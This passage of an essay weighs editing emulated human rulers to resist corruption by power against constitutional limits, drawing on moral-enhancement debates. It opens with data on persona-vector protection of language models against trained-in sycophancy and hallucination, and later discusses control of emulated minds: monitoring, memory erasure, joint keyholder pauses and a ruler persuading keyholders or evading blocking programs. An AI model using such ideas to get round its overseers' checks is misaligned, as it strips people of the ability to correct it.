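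| Model | Trait in the training examples | Trait level after protection | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen 14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

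The protection only partly worked, and protecting against hallucination changed the models' willingness to help with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was mostly welcome. Tang and colleagues think it may have offset damage from training, since the hallucination examples seem to have made the models much more willing to comply. But on another safety test, the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% when it was protected against sycophancy.

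The usual test of the models' general knowledge would not have detected any of this, because scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the dose changed. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an editor who confirmed only that a dampened ruler was as clever as before would learn little about what else had changed.

Several differences make it doubtful that the method would work on an emulated brain. Researchers can get sycophantic answers from a model by telling it to be sycophantic. If they told a candidate to behave like a tyrant, they would record a decent person playing a tyrant. They could instead take the average across many copies that had held power and subtract the average across many that had not. That would cancel out what was particular to each copy's time in power but keep everything that ruling always involves, including the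 knowledge of being in charge. Removing the difference might leave a ruler who couldn't grasp that people were obeying it.

The models' structure is also convenient because each layer adds its results to one shared stream of numbers, so a change at a single point reaches all the later layers. Signals in a brain, by contrast, loop back and travel by many routes at once.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist (2026)* reports that some traits in language models resisted the standard procedure and that adjustable traits could interfere with one another when combined. The researchers recovered one resistant trait by using a vector from a related version of the same model. An editor might do the same between two copies of one person, but different people's brains have no such common origin. The paper leaves open whether its results apply to other models or persist after further training.

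### Why an edit may not last

A ruler's mind keeps learning after the edit. Flatterers praise its bad decisions, critics stay away, and its threats work. Training on bad examples raised sycophancy and hallucination in language models to 89% or more, and flatterers might have a similar effect on a ruler over a longer time.

The old conduct could also return through learning. Suppose an editor has removed an emulated ruler's pleasure in humiliating people. The ruler then loses its temper with a minister, and the minister's report arrives a week early. It shouts at the other ministers and gets the same result. After ten years it humiliates people every morning without enjoying it, because it has learned that this works. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar problem with treating psychopaths, whom therapy may make more dangerous by improving the social skills they use to manipulate people.

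Brains may also adjust to an edit. Langley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which serotonin levels fell during the first week on drugs like escitalopram and rose over the next two weeks. An accurate emulation would reproduce such adjustments, so a better copy might offset more of a simulated drug's effect. Software could hold one chemical at a fixed level however the brain adjusted, but the cells that respond to it could still become more or less sensitive.

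How often the editor would need to step in depends on how fast the disposition returns. Suppose a candidate's susceptibility is 10, an edit reduces it to 2, and each year in office closes 10% of the remaining gap. After *t* years it will be

10 − 8 × 0.9^*t*

which is 3.5 after two years, 7.2 after ten and 9.9 after 40. An examination just after the edit would give a very misleading picture of a long reign. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be close to zero or so high that the edit lasted a month.

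An editor could stop the ruler from learning, but then the ruler's knowledge of the country would soon be out of date. Freezing only the edited synapses would be less drastic, though the ruler could still learn through other synapses that shouting works.

Shulman suggests regularly replacing copies with fresh ones from the same saved state, so that their values can't drift. In the example, replacing them every two years would keep susceptibility between 2 and 3.5. The copies he describes are soldiers, police and officials who accept being deleted after a short time. He warns that the same technique could support either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

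Replacing an emulated mind with a fresh copy of its saved state works less well for a head of government. Each new copy would know nothing of the past two years and have to rely on a briefing, and the people with the most to gain from writing it would be the advisers who had flattered the last copy. Any flaw the examiner missed in the saved state would also be in every new copy.

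## Whether to edit rulers or to limit their power

Even if an edit worked and lasted, supporters of editing would still have to defend premise 5, that making the edit is permissible and adds safety beyond what limits on power provide. Courts, elections and term limits have restrained many rulers without altering their brains, so supporters need to show that such limits leave a danger that editing would reduce.

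### The case for changing people

The nearest existing debate is about moral bioenhancement, the use of genetic, chemical or other biological means to improve people's moral motives. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose members knew each other and could affect only their immediate surroundings. People now have weapons that could end life on Earth, and each decade more people will be able to use them. Moral education has probably not kept up, so Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look for biological means as well.

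Persson and Savulescu's argument relies on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any ever get the chance to save as many. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had called an earlier version of this claim absurd, citing the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu reply that such a chance arises only when many lives are already in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place and falls if someone removes one.

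A president has more chances to do good than a driver does, because a president can fund millions of vaccinations with one signature. But a president can also start a war in an afternoon, so power is probably still more useful for harm than for good. This asymmetry supports limiting rulers' power at least as well as it supports editing rulers, because taking some power away would prevent more harm than good.

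Persson and Savulescu also wrote, in a passage Harris quotes, that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Requiring it only of rulers would be a much smaller demand, since anyone could avoid the edit by not seeking office.

Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying further cognitive enhancement until after moral enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement itself. They attribute this ordering to Persson and Savulescu, who deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. The order could matter a great deal for emulations, because the first ones may run very fast before anybody knows how to dampen corruption by power in them.

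Speed is also the main reason to think limits might fail. If a court takes 30 days to rule on a decree, an emulation running at a hundred times human speed has about eight years of its own time to prepare for the judgment.

Superior knowledge is a second reason. *Over-Accountability* (Stephenson and Gersen 2023) shows that even fully rational citizens may reward bad actions when they know too little. For example, voters may think a bridge is unsafe when the president has seen tests proving that it is sound. If she keeps it open, they will suspect the toll company of bribing her, so she closes it before the election and they thank her. Having to answer to voters made her decision worse. An emulation that knew far more than its citizens might face such choices every day. Dampening would not help much, because a decent president who wanted another term to do good might also close the bridge.

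### Emulations and other people's interests

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley (2023) argues that emulations would not be aligned with other people, meaning their goals would not reliably serve anyone else's wellbeing. Humans aren't aligned in this sense either. A person who wants food and safety for himself may not want them for strangers, and societies need police and locks even though most people have a conscience. Dearnaley would entrust absolute power only to a mind with no self-interested desires, and he thinks even extremely good parents fall short of that.

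He concludes that making an emulation this trustworthy would be technically harder than aligning an AI. It would also come "with a political nightmare bolted on top of it", because somebody would have to persuade all the emulations to accept the change. He proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest emulation. Emulations that wanted to use their digital advantages might have to give up mental privacy, accept modification or live under close supervision.

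A commenter replied that people who could not work out how to align an AI might edit, monitor and control an emulation instead. The commenter expected this to work better than with an unfamiliar artificial network, because neuroscientists already know a lot about brains and experimenters could read and change every part of an emulated one. But the commenter called the idea dystopian and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake.

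Full access gives emulations little advantage over artificial networks, because engineers can already read and change every number in a network, as the work on persona vectors shows. The emulation's main advantage is that it starts as a human being, usually with a conscience. Dampening also has a more modest aim than Dearnaley's, which is to keep a ruler as decent in office as she was before. She would still have faults, but most people could live quite happily under her if a court could correct her mistakes. If nothing could correct them, Dearnaley's standard seems about right.

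The political difficulty is harder to answer. The candidates who most want unchecked power have the most reason to refuse the edit, and nobody could force it on an emulation that had already taken control. Dearnaley's own solution assumes that someone has built an AI fit to have authority over everybody, but a society with such an AI would have little need for an emulated ruler.

### Distrusting one's own reasons

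Yudkowsky followed his essay on power with *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), which describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". If evolution made people feel righteous when they are about to seize power, the feeling is poor evidence that seizing it would help anyone. He proposes a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. A weaker rule, against cheating when it only *seems* to benefit the tribe, would fail because everyone would say that in their own case the benefit is real.

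Feeling sure that one would rule well is weak evidence that one would. Suppose 100 people consider seizing power, and five of them would rule well. If all five feel sure that they would, and so do 76 of the other 95, a person who feels sure has a 5 in 81 chance of being right. That is about 6%, barely higher than the 5% chance for someone picked at random from the 100.

Yudkowsky exempts minds that lack the flaw. He thinks a well-designed AI would no more become corrupt than its transistors would bleed. Supporters of dampening could claim the same exemption for an edited emulation, but the emulation would need to know that the edit had worked, and one whose edit had failed might feel just as sure. The editors' confidence isn't much better evidence, because they have ordinary human brains and some may hope for posts in the new government.

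In the discussion of his earlier essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people should praise the framer of a working constitution above the wisest king. One reader had asked why a person who knows that power corrupts shouldn't take it, since he would probably rule a little better than whoever took it instead. Another answered that refusing power may mean nobody gets it. Supporters of dampening therefore have to compare an edited absolute ruler both with an unedited one and with no absolute ruler.

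### Who chooses the edit

Whoever edits the ruler may hold more power than the ruler. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out that if people are bad enough to need moral enhancement, their policies for carrying it out will share their defects. Enhancing people before any policies exist would be hasty.

In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that enhancers would have power over the people they enhanced. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which implies that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow also expects that people would use any technology for shaping dispositions for harm much more often than for good.

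When the edited mind is a ruler's, the danger extends to everyone ruled. An editor could weaken a candidate's pleasure in giving orders and, at the same time, make the candidate slightly more easily convinced by the editor's advice. The candidate would become a modest, considerate ruler who agreed with the editor on matters such as mining rights. Testing copies for tyranny would not reveal the second edit, because it would not make the ruler tyrannical.

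The best reply is that flawed people often protect themselves against their flaws, as when a heavy drinker gives a friend his car keys before a party. Rival parties could each send examiners to compare the candidate's mind before and after the edit, and reject any change they couldn't explain. They wouldn't have to agree on what a perfect person is like, because the standard for dampening is the candidate's motives before taking office. But they would sometimes disagree about which later changes were for the worse. For example, a president who stops deferring to her church after two years in office may have become arrogant or learned something about the church.

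This is a good reply as long as the rivals are strong enough to refuse. It means a country has to divide control of the editing before it can trust the edit, so dampening can't replace the division of power.

### Consent and identity

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma. To make sure she is safe, the company that creates her watches her thoughts, deceives her about where she is, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she makes a bad choice. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her. One is brainwashing, and another is stunting, which includes impairing her capacity to seek power and so comes close to dampening. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require the company to justify itself.

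The company can't solve the problem by making Emma agree. The process of making her agree would begin without her consent, and she couldn't give informed consent while the company was deceiving her. Her mind would also keep changing, so consent at one stage would not guarantee consent at the next. Bradley and Saad add that a procedure that mainly benefits other people, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, requires stronger evidence of consent.

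A candidate for office is better placed than Emma to consent. The company made Emma from the scans of thousands of people, so there was no earlier Emma it could have asked. The candidate could talk to her own doctor and lawyer before anyone scanned her brain, then consent, or refuse and do something else. Staying unedited might not preserve her character in office either, since power could corrupt her without anyone asking for her consent.

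Consent also counts for less if the edit turns the ruler who gave it into someone else. Slightly reducing how strongly power affects her seems no more threatening to her identity than the changes people go through in marriage or grief. But if the edit replaced her political convictions, she might reasonably think of the resulting ruler as somebody else.

Using copies for testing is harder to defend. Examiners may have to deceive dozens of them and then delete them, and Bradley and Saad count both deception and destruction among the ten wrongs. Each copy would remember volunteering, but might want to withdraw if it learned the truth. Examiners could store the copies instead of deleting them, but someone would have to decide whether and when to run them again.

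A defender can argue that harming a few copies is a lesser evil than letting a tyrant harm millions. Bradley and Saad distrust such arguments because people have often used them to excuse atrocities against outsiders, though they don't rule out every justification for such treatment. But the defence is much weaker if a good constitution would protect the same millions without harming any copies.

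### The freedom to do wrong

Harris quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that without the freedom to fall, good conduct is not a choice and has no virtue. He also doubts that anyone could target bad motives precisely. For example, a person edited to feel less aversion to others might feel too little aversion to a man who tortured their friend.

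Persson and Savulescu answer the point about freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, then causing them to more often do what they think is good takes no freedom away. If freedom requires that causes do not fully determine choices, the edit can't fully determine them either. This answer is inadequate because it treats all causes alike, while Sparrow objects that one of the causes would be another person with a purpose of their own.

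Douglas replies more simply in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people may have the capacity to be moral, as Harris says, but temptation often stops them from using it, so reducing temptation can help them act morally. This argument fits dampening well, because a dampened ruler could still steal, but holding office would be less likely to make her want to.

Freedom to act differs from freedom to choose, and Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that a person who can't act on immoral motives may still have them. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend an imaginary God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom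 it takes away. In *Enharrisment*, another reply to Harris, they say that other values, such as wellbeing, might justify the machine even though it isn't moral enhancement as they understand it.

Engineers could limit an emulated ruler's power with something cruder, such as a program that blocks orders to fire on a crowd. A ruler who still wanted the crowd dead would look for a way around the program, which is a reason to change the motive as well.

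Harris's argument about virtue is weak when applied to rulers. Constitutions already forbid presidents to do many terrible things, and few people object that this deprives presidents of a chance to show restraint. His worry about precision is more serious, because the drugs and persona vectors that researchers have tried had side effects.

### False assurance

In the invented country, 40% of rulers abused their power, and perfect dampening cut this to 25%. If courts and auditors stopped nine out of ten abusive rulers, an average of four in every 100 undampened rulers would get away with abuse, compared with 2.5 in every 100 dampened rulers. But if the auditors relaxed because they trusted the edit, and only eight in ten abusers were stopped, five in every 100 dampened rulers would get away with it. Dampening makes this country safer only if the courts and auditors still stop more than 84%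 of abusers.

A greater danger is that people would create an office they would otherwise never allow. Few voters today would accept a world president who controlled every army and answered to no court. They might accept one if experts certified that the candidate was incorruptible, but if the experts were wrong, nobody could remove the president.

Defenders of dampening can reply that all safety measures, including car brakes, make some people careless, and that this isn't a good reason to remove them. A law could forbid giving a dampened ruler any power that an undampened one may not have. This would help, but a popular ruler certified as incorruptible would be well placed to argue for repealing it. Alternatively, the editors could hide from the auditors which rulers had been edited. This would keep the auditors alert, but the public couldn't hold the editors to account.

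### Evidence that limits work

Experiments suggest that the right kind of accountability can prevent power from making people more selfish. In three studies published in 2013, participants made financial decisions with other people's money and could benefit at those people's expense. Power made participants more self-serving only when they lacked suitable accountability. Having to answer for how they made a decision reduced self-serving choices and curbed the effect of power.

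The studies distinguished having to explain a decision from having to answer for its results. A fund manager who answers only for results can gamble with pensions and hope to be lucky, which is harder for one who has to explain why the gamble suits the pensioners. Explaining the decision might also help the president whose bridge was sound, if voters were willing to read the engineers' tests. But many rulers, unlike participants in an experiment, can dismiss the person they answer to.

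Groups also restrain leaders informally. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) argues that leaders have to serve the group's interests because subordinates can form alliances against them. It describes elections and external boards as formal versions of older methods such as gossip. In a sorority with 55 members, the women gossiped about most were well known but disliked, and they described themselves as colder and more willing to manipulate people.

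Keltner and colleagues take this as evidence that gossip identifies people who are unfit for power. It doesn't show that gossip stopped any of them from doing anything, and constant gossip may have made them colder. The researchers also describe groups of four to eight students who met weekly for four weeks, in which people who overrated their own status became less liked. Being disliked may strongly restrain a student, but a dictator can stay in power for 30 years while disliked.

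Owen and Davidson favour term limits, but *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?* (Jarrett, 2009) quotes them as saying that nothing can replace self-control, modesty, the ability to be laughed at and the ability to listen to advisers. These are traits of the leader, so someone who favours editing rulers could claim some support from the same passage.

Owen told The Conversation that his wife and an assistant of 30 years tell him when he is behaving badly. He calls such people "toe-holders", a term he credits to Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt is not on Owen's list of hubristic leaders, but Howe died in 1936, nine years before Roosevelt's presidency ended, so his influence can't explain much of that. Leaders who keep candid friends may also be the ones who need them least.

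### Limits on an emulated ruler

A term limit written for humans would be nearly useless against a fast emulation. At a hundred times human speed, a four-year term would last 400 years for the ruler. Legislators would have to measure the term in the time the ruler experiences or cap the ruler's speed. They would also have to stop a former ruler's copies from standing for office. Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one biological person share a single vote, and they could also share a single allowance of terms.

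Candid human friends would have trouble keeping up with a ruler who ran 100 times as fast as they did. If one of them slept on a question for eight hours, the ruler would wait 33 days for an answer. An emulated adviser could keep pace, provided it ran on hardware that the ruler didn't control and couldn't switch off. The adviser could be a copy of the ruler made before the ruler took office, which would remember what the ruler used to think of presidents who jail journalists. However, the copy would share the ruler's weaknesses, and the influence that comes with advising a head of state could corrupt it too.

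A ruler that staffed the ministries with its own copies would face no independent alliance of subordinates, and it could read the gossip of any other emulated officials who ran on its servers. A ban on filling government posts with copies of the ruler would therefore help to preserve several other limits, and it is probably more important than any term limit.

Courts don't have to think as fast as the ruler if they can delay its actions. A law could give judges 30 days to examine each decree before it takes effect. The ruler might spend eight subjective years thinking up arguments, but it couldn't arrest anybody in the meantime. The delay would also slow government in an emergency, when an emulation's speed would be most useful.

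An emulation also depends on hardware, which people could control jointly. Suppose any three of five keyholders can pause the ruler. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a necessary pause will fail less than 1% of the time. If the ruler is persuasive enough to raise that chance to 50%, the pause will fail half the time, and requiring a majority of a larger odd number of keyholders wouldn't help. It might be safer if the keyholders never spoke to the ruler.

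The keyholders could abuse their position too, by threatening to pause a ruler who had done nothing wrong. But pausing is a gentle way to remove a ruler, who can be restarted unharmed. Dearnaley observes that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. He wonders whether a comfortable protection programme would persuade more of them to step down. For an emulation, this might mean guaranteed hardware in a neutral country.

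### Using edits and limits together

Bradley and Saad suggest that it would be safer to both align an emulation's values and prevent it from developing capabilities that would be dangerous if its values changed, though they think either measure could wrong the emulation. The two measures would protect against different failures. A court that can release prisoners protects an innocent man whether an emulated ruler arrested him because power had corrupted it, because it had always hated his party, or because a rival general demanded the arrest. Dampening the ruler's tendency to be corrupted by power addresses only the first cause, though it may also make the ruler less inclined to pack the court.

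Limits on a ruler's power should also make dampening easier, if people with less power change less. But the limits could hide a failing edit. The ruler may be behaving well only because judges are watching, and the failure may not show until they are gone. Auditors could look for early signs of failure by recording the orders that a ruler drafts and withdraws, as well as those it issues.

If dampening wears off, editors would need regular access to the ruler's mind. A parliament that disliked the ruler's policies could then call them signs of corruption and demand another edit. To avoid this, the ruler might obey whoever controlled the editors.

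Dampening would be safest in a country whose institutions could keep the editors honest, but such a country would need it least because those institutions could also limit the ruler. Nobody could force it on a ruler who had escaped all limits, even though the need would be greatest there. The most plausible exception is an emergency such as a war, when a country may deliberately suspend some of its limits on the ruler for a year. Its safety then depends partly on whether the ruler is willing to give the extra powers back.
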